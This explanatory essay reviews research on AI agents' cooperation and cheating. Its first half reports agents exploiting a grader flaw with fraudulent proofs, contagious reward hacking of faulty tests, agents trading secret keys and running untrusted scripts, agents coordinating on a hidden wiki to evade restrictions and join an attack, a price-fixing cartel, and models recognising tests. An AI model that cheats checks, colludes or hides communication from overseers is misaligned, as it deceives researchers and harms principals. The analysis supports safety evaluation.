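Of all the agents, 14 percent cheated and 24 percent objected. Only 38 agents knew about the flaw, and of those, 37 percent cheated and 63 percent objected. The second pair of figures is a better measure of how these agents behave when they have the chance to cheat. The first pair depends heavily on how soon the problems ran out, because most agents had no time to discover what was happening.

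A count of accepted proofs would have been badly misleading. It would have shown the group finishing every problem and suddenly almost doubling its pace, from one proof every 92 seconds to one every 48, although it had presumably solved many of the easier problems first.

Counting how often agents helped each other is also difficult in this run. The exploit first spread through the library, where the software automatically published each successful file, so an agent could pass on the method without deciding to help anyone. Agents later described the exploit in messages to one another, and only these messages are evidence that they chose to share it.

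One whistleblower stopped proving theorems until the organisers restored integrity, another called the event "a sham" on the public board, and several proposed repairs to the grader. Some converts also proposed repairs, so the groups in the table overlap more than the percentages show. None of this stopped the cheating. Agents could send complaints to the organisers, but nobody read them during the run, and agents could not dispute a fraudulent proof or remove it from the library.

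Clark also lists reasons that agents gave for cheating. Some saw dubious proofs enter the library and concluded that the threat in their prompt was a bluff. Others were working honestly on a problem when it left the pool, which happened as soon as the grader accepted any proof of it. These self-reports are plausible, but no one can tell from the log what the same agents would have done if the library had contained only honest proofs.

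Although the run had 100 agents, it is also only a single observation of how cheating spreads, because one discovery led to everything that followed. In a second run, the agents might not find the flaw, or the first to find it might report it.

### Why a log can't show that cheating is contagious

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied the spread of cheating in 17 preregistered experiments, with the design, sample size and main analysis of each recorded before it began. Agents received programming problems in which one of the tests they could see was faulty, so that correct code always failed it. The instructions told them not to bypass the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault. It cheated if it broke the rule to make the faulty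 test pass.

Software flagged suspicious submissions, and AI readers that didn't know which condition an agent was in checked every flagged submission and a random tenth of the rest. In the first version of the software, 78 percent of the flags were correct. A revised version raised this to more than 99 percent.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments, cheated 7 percent of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put copies of it into teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of their code. The software marked each submission in the record "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it failed. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

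This looks like overwhelming evidence of contagion, but the cheats in these records came from live teammates, and teammates work on the same problem. Suppose that half the problems are hard and tempt 40 percent of agents to cheat, that the other half are easy and tempt 2 percent, and that no agent pays any attention to the others. Each agent has six teammates. On a hard problem, the chance that at least one of them cheats is 1 − 0.6⁶, or 95 percent, and on an easy problem it is 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11 percent. Agents with a cheating teammate are therefore mostly those with hard problems. Their cheating rate is

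(0.953 × 0.40 + 0.114 × 0.02) / (0.953 + 0.114) ≈ 36 percent

The rate among agents without a cheating teammate is 4 percent. The log would show a ninefold difference with no contagion at all.

Agents that use a hidden message board may also be more inclined to cheat than other agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents may be unlikely to find such a board unless they are already looking for ways to cheat.

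In research with people, random assignment solves this problem. If a coin toss decides who sees the cheat, the two groups will differ only by chance in everything else, including how tempting their problems are. With language models, an experimenter can match the groups even more closely by giving fresh copies of one model the same problems and changing one line of what they read. In a typical experiment, Vaid ran 84 agents per condition, six on each of 14 problems. Any difference too large to be chance must then come from the changed line.

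### Changing one line of the record

The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in several of these matched comparisons.

| What Vaid changed | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| Put one accepted cheat in the record | 44% | 96% |
| Added that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| Added an honest agent's refusal to the record | 96% | 93% |
| Added an honest agent's warning to the team chat (cheat not labelled) | 64% | 21% |
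| Showed an accepted cheat on the previous problem | 32% | 70% |
| The same, but a new agent took over with only written notes | 32% | 39% |

Seeing an accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent, a smaller increase than the gap between 4 and 94 percent in the live teams. The starting rate of 44 percent is surprising because the same model cheated only 7 percent of the time when alone. The likely cause is a sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to single agents with nothing else to see, 30 of 68 cheated. Other models started lower. With one accepted cheat in view, GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9 to 86 percent and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17 to 58 percent.

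A cheat in the record seems to influence agents both by showing that the team tolerates cheating and by showing how to do it. Agents cheated much more after seeing a cheat labelled "accepted" than after seeing the same code labelled "rejected", so approval has an effect of its own. But most agents copied even a rejected cheat. When Vaid replaced the automatic labels with an AI reviewer, the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. A working example with no author or label also raised cheating among single agents, from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.

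The habit carried over to a new problem within the same conversation but mostly disappeared when a new agent continued from the first agent's notes. This suggests that a company may be able to undo much of the damage by starting a new session without the old record.

The headline total of 20,111 agents counts an agent once for every round it took part in. Counting each agent only once gives about 12,400. Four-fifths of the total ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid notes that Hu and co-authors found an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, much more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy cheats from teammates' code, so Opus 5.5's result may not hold for other versions or tasks.

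### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first of two programming problems, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

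That comparison is closer to observational log data than to the matched experiments. Vaid decided where to place the planted cheater, but after the first round, an agent's exposure to cheating depended on what its neighbours chose to do. On the second problem, no other agent cheated in any of 3,055 recorded decisions, a third of the network data, even though a planted agent was cheating there as well. If the 2 percent includes those decisions, part of the gap reflects the difference between the problems. The matched experiments make contagion the natural explanation for most of the gap, but the difference between 44 and 2 percent does not measure how much one cheating neighbour changes an agent's behaviour.

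Vaid chose which networks received warnings, which makes the comparison between networks with and without them more reliable. Warnings from the honest agents kept cheating to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without warnings. The shape of the network made less difference. Cheating reached 34 percent of agents when links were random and 26 percent when neighbours were also linked to one another, but the experiment had too few networks to show whether this difference was real.

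### When a report works

DeepMind's agents reported cheating without prompting, but the system didn't respond to their reports, so the run couldn't show what the reports would have achieved if it had. Vaid planted the warnings, so those experiments measure the effect of a report but not how readily agents make one.

The effect of a warning depended most on whether it came before the cheat was accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, and 82 percent did if the record showed the cheat as already accepted. DeepMind's whistleblowers faced the harder case, because the library had accepted fraudulent proofs before they could object. More warnings also reduced cheating. With one unlabelled cheat in a record of six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

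Quiet honesty did less to prevent cheating. A refusal filed in the record barely changed the cheating rate, and seeing six honest teammates fail the test raised it from 0 to 14 percent, perhaps because their failure showed that honest work would not pass. Counting only refusals would give full credit to an agent whose example led others to cheat. The agent isn't at fault, but this is a reason to measure the effect of a report separately from the willingness to make one.

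An experiment on reporting also has to include work with nothing wrong in it, because if every problem contains a faulty test, an agent that always complains about the tests will look perfectly honest. Vaid's first experiment included sound tests but used only GPT-5.6 Luna, so Claude's 84 correct reports don't show how often it would raise a false alarm. On a real project, false accusations would waste teammates' time, as the needless paid checks did in the password game.

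### Secrets in exchange for help

Suppose a purchasing agent can't get an order through, and another company's agent offers to fix the problem in return for the login to the first company's account. If the purchasing agent accepts, it completes its task and repays a favour, but it also gives away a login it had no right to trade.

Udinmwen (2026), in *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*, reports research in which cheap AI coding models with stalled tasks disclosed secret keys when other agents offered to help. Some agents may give a key to anyone who asks, so measuring the effect of such an offer requires matched trials in which the same help comes without conditions.

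Udinmwen reports that the coding agents also responded to pressure that did not come from a peer, running untrusted scripts twice as often when told that failure would lead to their replacement. Longer contact also seems to make agents more likely to violate privacy. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) simulated a social network with thousands of agents over a month and found more privacy violations in extended exchanges than in single-message tests. A test in which an agent refuses a single request for a password may therefore overestimate how well the agent keeps secrets at work.

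Conditional help can be benign. Tit-for-tat uses it to sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where an agent that returns favours would score well for trustworthiness. But when an agent is asked for a secret key in exchange for help, returning the favour is a failure because the agent's principal bears the harm.

### Cooperation against the principal

In June 2026, agents that appeared to be OpenAI's used an obscure German wiki as a message board. They were supposed to be working on a web search task, but traded answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. Clark reports 18,000 posts, and OpenAI has acknowledged the incident. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers later traced likely activity by such agents to at least 14 websites. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,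 reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

These agents are highly cooperative by most of the measures in this field. They answered questions, shared what they learned and sometimes gave up their own advantage for the group, which is what a public goods game rewards. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists collusion as a separate failure from conflict and failure to coordinate. The same behaviour that would fix a conflict can produce collusion, as when competing sellers agree on prices.

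An experimenter who scores cooperation therefore has to specify whom the agent cooperated with and whom that harmed. In the DeepMind run, an agent that sent the exploit to a teammate helped that teammate but harmed the researchers and every agent still working honestly. A whistleblower cooperated with everyone except the cheats. If an experimenter counted only help between agents, the agent that shared the exploit would score higher than the whistleblower.

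Logs show what help agents gave each other, so a researcher can count help that advanced the assigned task separately from help that undermined it, and give each a rate per opportunity. Some entries will still be hard to classify. DeepMind's agents had instructions to collaborate as well as a rule against cheating, so an agent that described the flaw to another agent might have been spreading it or asking whether to report it. The two agents' next actions are usually better evidence than the message.

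Isolating agents would stop them from sharing cheats, but also from sharing warnings, which cut cheating by two-thirds in one of Vaid's experiments. The DeepMind researchers favour giving agents open channels that people can audit, along with ways to dispute results and penalise cheats. Clark adds that people could monitor those channels for deception. Agents could still set up a hidden channel, as the agents on the wiki did, and a log of only the official channel would then make the team look well behaved.

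## Whether a score in one setting predicts behaviour in another

A company choosing a purchasing agent wants to know how the agent will treat suppliers and competitors over months of ordinary work. The company can look up how often a model cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma, but that score helps only if it transfers, meaning that it predicts behaviour in the other setting.

### Four kinds of transfer

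| What changes | Example | Statistic that would show transfer |
|---|---|---|
| The wording | The same payoffs in cents instead of dollars | Change in each model's cooperation rate, which should be near zero |
| The game | A trust game instead of a prisoner's dilemma | Correlation between the models' scores in the two games |
| The partners or situation | Strangers instead of copies of the same model | Drop in a model's score, compared with the drop for a fixed baseline agent |
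| The kind of task | A month of purchasing instead of a game | How much game scores improve a prediction of conduct at work, once the prediction includes general ability |

An average over several models can hide a failure to transfer. Suppose two models have these cooperation rates:

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| **Model B** | 50% | 60% | 55% |
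| **Average** | 60% | 50% | |

A company that picked Model A for its score in setting 1 would get the less cooperative agent in setting 2. This is easy to miss because the group average falls by only 10 points, which looks like fairly good transfer, and the models tie when each one's scores are averaged across the two settings.

Testing only two models can't show whether scores in two settings are correlated, because the correlation between two points is always 1 or −1. With ten models, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.63 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and with 41 models, it must be stronger than about 0.31.

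Noisy scores also limit how strongly results from two settings can correlate. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a test whose scores correlate at only 0.40 when it is repeated. Those scores can't be expected to correlate above √0.40, or 0.63, even with something measured perfectly. If both tests are that noisy, the limit is 0.40. An experimenter who finds a weak correlation between two games should therefore check whether each game gives similar scores when repeated. This matters for Affonso's results because the rates for each frontier model are based on fewer than a hundred cooperation games.

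### The same game in other units and languages

In theory, multiplying every payoff by the same positive number should not change how players behave. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds for language models. Five commercial models played copies of themselves in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, presented as a criminal interrogation. If both players cooperated, each got 2 penalty points, and if both defected, each got 6. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got 10.

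The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000, and ran every version in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. In all, 10,000 pairs of agents played. Each agent's prompt described it as either "cooperative" or "selfish". The last two columns show the cooperation rate of the "cooperative" agents minus that of the "selfish" ones, in percentage points.

| Model | Lowest rate at any scale | Highest rate | Range | Persona effect, penalties of 1 or less | Persona effect, larger penalties |
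|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | 8.1 | −22 | +21 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | 9.5 | −91 | −68 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | 19.0 | −46 | +22 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | 24.3 | −14 | +2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | 63.6 | −44 | −30 |

Some range across ten averages would appear by chance, but when the researchers shuffled the scale labels, they almost never got ranges this large. Grok had both the lowest and the highest rate of any model, so it must have ranked last of the five at one scale and first at another, although the game was the same. The average over all five models varied by only 15.4 points, a smaller range than three of the models had individually, because some models cooperated more as the penalties grew while others cooperated less.

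Claude looks like the most stable model only because its average combines two personas whose changes largely cancel out. With tiny penalties, the "selfish" Claude agents cooperated 22 points more than the "cooperative" ones, and with larger penalties they cooperated 21 points less. Every agent had a persona, so the experiment can't show how stable Claude would be without one.

Qwen cooperated far more when told to be selfish, whatever the scale, and Han and colleagues could not establish why. A model playing a suspect under interrogation might take an instruction to be "cooperative" to mean cooperating with the police. If so, the score partly measures how the model interprets the story. The harmony game that De Melo and colleagues used, in which cooperation always gives the higher payoff, would help to show whether the models understood the penalties.

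The effect of scale also depended on the language. Within each model, the range across scales was about twice as wide in some languages as in others, and the language with the most cooperation differed from model to model. However, the Arabic and Chinese prompts are flawed because they pair a list of penalties with an instruction to maximise a reward. This flaw was the same at every scale, so it can't explain why behaviour changed with scale within one language, but it makes comparisons between languages unreliable. The smallest penalties also involve decimals, so the experiment can't separate a reaction to small numbers from a reaction to decimal notation.

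### The same game as another story

A change of story is harder to interpret than a change of units, because a story can tell the agent something about its partner. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, compare a meeting between chief executives with a conversation between friends who want a compromise. They read the cooperation rates off charts that Lorè and Heydari had published for three models from 2023, rather than running new trials. They used 24 of the 60 combinations of model, game and story, and the table covers two of the four games.

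| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, business | Prisoner's dilemma, friends | Harmony game, business | Harmony game, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9% | 32% | 19% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 3% | 91% | 86% | 100% |

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues propose a robustness score that is 1 if a model's choices are the same in both stories and 0 if they are completely different. Based on the rates in the table, GPT-4 scores about 0.05 in the prisoner's dilemma. A model can also get a high score by playing equally badly in both stories. GPT-3.5 has the best overall score, 0.967, even though it cooperated only 19 percent of the time in the business version of the harmony game, where defecting is never the better choice.

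This study is very weak evidence. It adds no observations to Lorè and Heydari's, its margins of error don't account for mistakes in reading the charts, and current models may not react like GPT-4. The researchers also shrank every effect by an arbitrary 30 percent to be cautious, so they report that the friendly story raised cooperation by 31 points on average, while the rates they started from give 44.

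Reacting to the story may not be a mistake. A user may well want an agent to be kinder to a friend than to a business rival, and people also cooperate at different rates when the same dilemma has a different name. The payoff-scaling experiment is stronger evidence of unreliability because a change of units gives the agent no such reason to change its choice.

Smaller changes in wording may matter less. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, rewrote numbered game instructions as ordinary prose. The average score of 41 models moved by only 0.007 on a scale from 0 (best for the group) to 1 (the selfish equilibrium). But changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out in this average, as they partly did across payoff scales.

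### From one game to another

Affonso's data give some evidence on whether a score in one game carries over to another. Across the 25 models, trust scores broadly followed cooperation rates. The trust scores ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano, the least cooperative model, to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the most cooperative.

It is less clear whether a model's cooperation rate predicts how hard it bargains. In the Nash demand game, two players each claim a share of a sum and typically get nothing if their claims add up to more than the whole. Affonso concludes that cooperation and hard bargaining are unrelated, because models demanded between 32 and 51 percent whatever their cooperation rate. But the same paper reports that Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41 percent, while OpenAI's newest models, which cooperated much less, demanded more. This suggests that more cooperative models demand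 somewhat less. The correlation between cooperation rate and share demanded across all 25 models would show which is right.

Some behaviour transfers poorly between games. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the share of promises that a model broke varied by more than 60 percentage points from game to game. An intervention that increases cooperation in one game can also have less effect in another. Most models in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma when told that their partner was similar to them, but the same information had much less effect in a public goods game with more than two players. In the stag hunt, it affected choices mainly when the similarity score was low.

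*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models ten established choice tests and five new ones, such as dividing money between themselves and someone else, and compares the preferences these choices imply with those inferred from strategic games. The comparison is useful because a model that cares about its partner may still defect in a game if it expects the partner to defect, and a choice test without an opponent removes that reason.

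### Unfamiliar partners and situations

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe a 2024 contest designed to measure transfer. Twenty-five teams wrote agents that all ran on the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, so the teams competed only on the code around it. The agents had to act in five kinds of situation:

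- friends choosing a pub
- fruit merchants haggling over prices
- workers deciding whether to strike
- two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders
- contestants on a reality show playing the prisoner's dilemma and similar games

The teams developed their agents on public scenarios, but the organisers scored them on 14 hidden ones with unfamiliar characters. In some, copies of the agent made up the majority, to test whether they kept cooperating when outsiders joined them. Others tested whether the agent adapted to the habits of strangers when they were the majority.

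The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible result) to 1 (the highest). Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' simple baseline agent. Scores were 10 to 20 points lower in scenarios that called for skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

Several teams reported that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that these agents may have fitted the public scenarios too closely, but the hidden ones may also have been harder. Comparing the agents' drops in score with the baseline agent's could separate these explanations. If the baseline fell from 0.50 on the public scenarios to 0.40 on the hidden ones, while an entrant fell from 0.60 to 0.42, greater difficulty would explain about 0.10 of the entrant's drop, and poor transfer the other 0.08.

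The hidden scenarios varied the partners, places and number of players within the same five kinds of situation, so even a perfect score would not have shown transfer to a new kind of problem. The model also sometimes produced meaningless answers. Current models would probably score higher, but they might improve just as much on the public scenarios, so a higher score alone wouldn't show better transfer.

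### When a matching average misleads

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* uses human data in which cooperation roughly halved when partners changed. None of the models reproduced this drop. One of them, Phi, cooperated about as often with a fixed partner as people did with changing ones, so comparing it with the wrong human baseline would show a near-perfect match. In the changing-partner condition, the models also had no record of the opponent's moves and faced an opponent without memory. Either difference could have affected their choices, which weakens the comparison.

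In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) compared LLM agents with humans in more detail by recreating an experiment in which more than 600 people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. In some networks, players were arranged on a grid and each had four neighbours. In others, the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. The researchers tried nine open models on a grid and continued with Llama 4, whose average cooperation was closest to the human average. In the table, "spread" is the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates.

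| Network | People, average | People, spread | Llama 4, average | Llama 4, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
| Uneven, fixed neighbours | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Uneven, changing neighbours | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 |

As a group, the agents behaved roughly like people. Their cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, and their averages were within 10 points of the human averages. Some of this resemblance comes from choosing the best of nine models.

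Individually, the Llama agents were much less like people. The human groups included both frequent cooperators and frequent defectors, while the Llama agents were mostly alike. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also simulated players who all cooperated at random, with a probability equal to the human average. In the uneven network with fixed neighbours, these random players matched the distribution of individual human cooperation rates better than Llama 4 did.

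The agents also followed different rules from humans when deciding whether to cooperate. On the grid with fixed neighbours, the probability that an agent would cooperate again after cooperating differed from the human probability by an average of 39 percentage points across different numbers of cooperating neighbours. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players reduced this gap to 25 points.

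An agent's decision rule determines how it behaves when the setting changes. A simulation that matches the average level of cooperation on a platform today could still wrongly predict the effect of a new payment rule, because its agents might react to the change differently from people.

### From games to shared work

Only one study seems to have directly tested whether game scores predict how well agents work together. Kumar and colleagues had 41 open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, play six games in groups. The same models then worked as teams of agents to analyse a dataset and write a scientific report. One team prepared the data, and others built a model, evaluated it and wrote up the results. The teams shared a budget of between $0.50 and $10, so a wasteful team could leave too little for the next. GPT-5.4 Mini scored the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness.

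The researchers estimated how each score changed with a model's behaviour in the games, controlling for model size, three ability benchmarks and the conditions of the task. The table gives the estimated change in each score, on a scale from 0 to 1, when a model's game measure is one standard deviation higher. An asterisk marks the only estimate that was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

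| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort in the weakest-link game | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Larger contribution to avoid a shared disaster | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Larger contribution to the group's pot | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| Taking more from a shared resource | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043* |
| Taking more when teammates can punish it | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
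| Taking more in the O-Ring game | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative profiles predict performance, but the table shows only that behaviour in the games is linked to work quality, not that more cooperative models do better work. Models that gave more to their group's pot wrote less accurate and less complete reports. Taking more from a shared resource was associated with much higher quality in one version of the game and much lower quality in the other. A model that takes a lot in one version probably does so in the other too, so the two effects are hard to estimate separately. If a model takes one standard deviation more in both, the two estimates nearly cancel, leaving a change in quality of +0.131.

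The O-Ring game has the most consistent results, but they are hard to interpret as cooperation. Each player takes between 0 and 10 units from a shared pool to do its part of a job, and each unit it takes lowers its payoff by 1. The job succeeds only if every team does good enough work, and each player then earns 20. If everyone takes 6 units, the job succeeds and each player gains 14. If everyone takes 5, it fails and each loses 5. If everyone takes 10, it succeeds but each gains only 10. Taking more can therefore help the group when a player would otherwise be free-riding, or hurt it when the extra units are wasted.

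The statistics may also look more certain than they are. The data have 3,473 rows, one for each combination of model and task conditions, but they cover only 41 models, and each model's game scores are the same in all of its rows. The published formula has no term for other lasting differences between models, so it treats the rows as more independent than they are. All the predictors together, including the task and general ability, explained about 30 percent of the variation in accuracy.

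Changing the prompt is a more direct test. When the researchers asked the models to think about what other players knew and wanted, the models came closer to the best group result in the games. In this case, the improvement mostly failed to transfer to work, where the same kind of prompt made reports slightly more complete but had no clear effect on their accuracy or quality.

The agents in this study all wanted a good report, so none had an obvious reason to deceive a teammate. No study appears to test whether game scores predict honesty, promise-keeping or cheating in agents' work. Individual cases can't answer this question. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest cooperation rate of Affonso's 25 models and also formed a price-fixing cartel in a vending machine simulation. Its cooperativeness might have transferred to a setting where it did harm, or the two results might be a coincidence.

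A suitable experiment would have several dozen models play standard games and then give them work in which they could cheat, such as Vaid's programming problems with a faulty test. If the game scores improved predictions of cheating for models the researchers had held back from the analysis, a company would have a reason to use the scores.

### The case against toy games

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that more prisoner's dilemma experiments are unlikely to help. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) points out that doubts about whether economic games predict real behaviour are older than language models. The foundation adds objections specific to AI agents, and some have held up better than others.

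A game with only two choices leaves out most of what makes cooperation difficult, such as finding out what a partner wants, however capable the model playing it. More complex scenarios don't fully solve this problem, because a model may fail in them through poor reasoning rather than unwillingness to cooperate.

If a model's behaviour depends on details of wording that are unrelated to the game, its score reflects the prompt as well as the model. The payoff-scaling results show that this was still true in 2026, at least for the mostly small, cheap models in that experiment. Nobody seems to have run the same test on the strongest current models.

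Models have read about the prisoner's dilemma many times. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) argues that they therefore retrieve the known solutions to famous games, while people reason with limited time and attention. But the known solution to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is to defect, and in an experiment Teo cites, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 percent of the time and people 37 percent. Models may also have learned from the many texts that praise cooperation. Researchers often replace "cooperate" and "defect" with colours or letters, but a capable model can still recognise the game from its payoffs.

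An agent that can't pursue a goal may cooperate by accident, and people may mistake this for safety. This problem affected older models, as GPT-3.5's play in the harmony game shows, and it still affects some small ones. It largely no longer applies to the best models, which can run a simulated business for a year and organise cartels while doing so.

A model may behave differently once it recognises a test, so its score may not predict its behaviour elsewhere. This objection has become stronger as models have improved. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised even a vending machine simulation as a test, and a bare table of payoffs is much easier to recognise as one.

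### What awareness does to a score

Experimenters can't assume that a model will behave better when it knows it is being tested. It might behave well because it expects someone to read the transcript, or badly because it thinks nobody will be hurt. When Claude Fable 5 considered skipping a payment to a simulated customer, it reasoned that nobody would be hurt.

Comparing runs with and without a mention of a test wouldn't measure how suspicion affects a model's behaviour, because a strange request may both make the model suspicious and change its behaviour for other reasons. A model can also suspect a test without writing it down.

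An experimenter could test this with random assignment, which also helped in the experiments on copied cheating. Matched copies of a purchasing agent would face the same decision, either in a bare prompt or at the end of a realistic month of emails and invoices. If the agent kept 95 percent of its promises in the bare version and 70 percent in the realistic one, its score on the bare test would be a poor guide to its behaviour at work. The added material might affect the agent in other ways, though, such as by giving it more to remember. Telling the agent that the order is real is a weaker method, because that sentence may sound like part of a test.

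### Measuring separate properties

The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes measuring the properties that produce cooperation instead of scoring whole scenarios. It lists more than twenty of them in five groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Basic motives | Altruism, spite, how much the agent values the future |
| Understanding itself and others | Predicting others' choices, judging whom to trust |
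| Communication and commitments | Keeping costly promises, persuading, deceiving |
| Norms | Recognising and following rules, punishing those who break them |
| Strategy | Pursuing goals, finding deals that benefit everyone, resisting exploitation |

Researchers would have to establish how strongly an agent has each property and how that property affects what happens when agents interact. They could measure a single property with many tasks, which makes it easier to rule out the influence of any one wording. Some of these tasks could also look more like ordinary work and less like a test. Whole scenarios would still be useful for checking predictions.

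Suppose a purchasing agent has to pay deposits towards joint orders with other companies, and 20 percent of its potential partners are dishonest. Separate tests show that the agent identifies 60 percent of dishonest partners and never rejects an honest one. If it deals with everyone it doesn't reject, it should pay deposits to dishonest partners in 0.20 × 0.40, or 8 percent, of all cases. Researchers could then simulate the joint orders to check this prediction. If the rate was about 8 percent, the agent's detection rate would have been enough to predict the result. If it was 15 percent, something else must matter, such as how easily a partner can talk the agent out of its suspicion.

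Under the proposal, a property measured in one task still has to predict behaviour in another. An agent that keeps promises about money may break promises about deadlines. An agent may also have an ability but not use it, like Sarker and colleagues' negotiators. The foundation acknowledges that results could depend heavily on how researchers define each property, and that a missing or badly defined property might make earlier work obsolete.

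### What standard games are still good for

One advantage of standard games over realistic tasks is that theory sometimes predicts exactly how a change should affect behaviour. Multiplying the payoffs should have had no effect on Grok's behaviour, so Han and colleagues could call the shift they observed unreliable. In a simulated month of purchasing, nobody could say how much an agent's behaviour should change when its orders become ten times larger.

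Games are also quick enough to repeat for every new model version, which is useful because cooperation rates can change sharply between versions. Kumar and colleagues needed a median of 1.5 minutes to run all six games once, compared with 10.4 minutes for a single run of the scientific work. Measuring many of the properties on the foundation's list also requires something like a game. For example, to find out whether an agent keeps a promise at a loss to itself, an experimenter has to know how much the agent loses by keeping it.

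A game can also disprove a claim about a model, even if it doesn't predict how the model behaves in real work. If a developer describes its model as cooperative and the model's cooperation rate falls by 60 percentage points when the payoffs change from whole numbers to decimals, the description is too general. A model that cooperates at every payoff scale, in every language and with every partner has passed a demanding test of consistency, but a company would still have to observe it dealing with suppliers to learn how it treats them.
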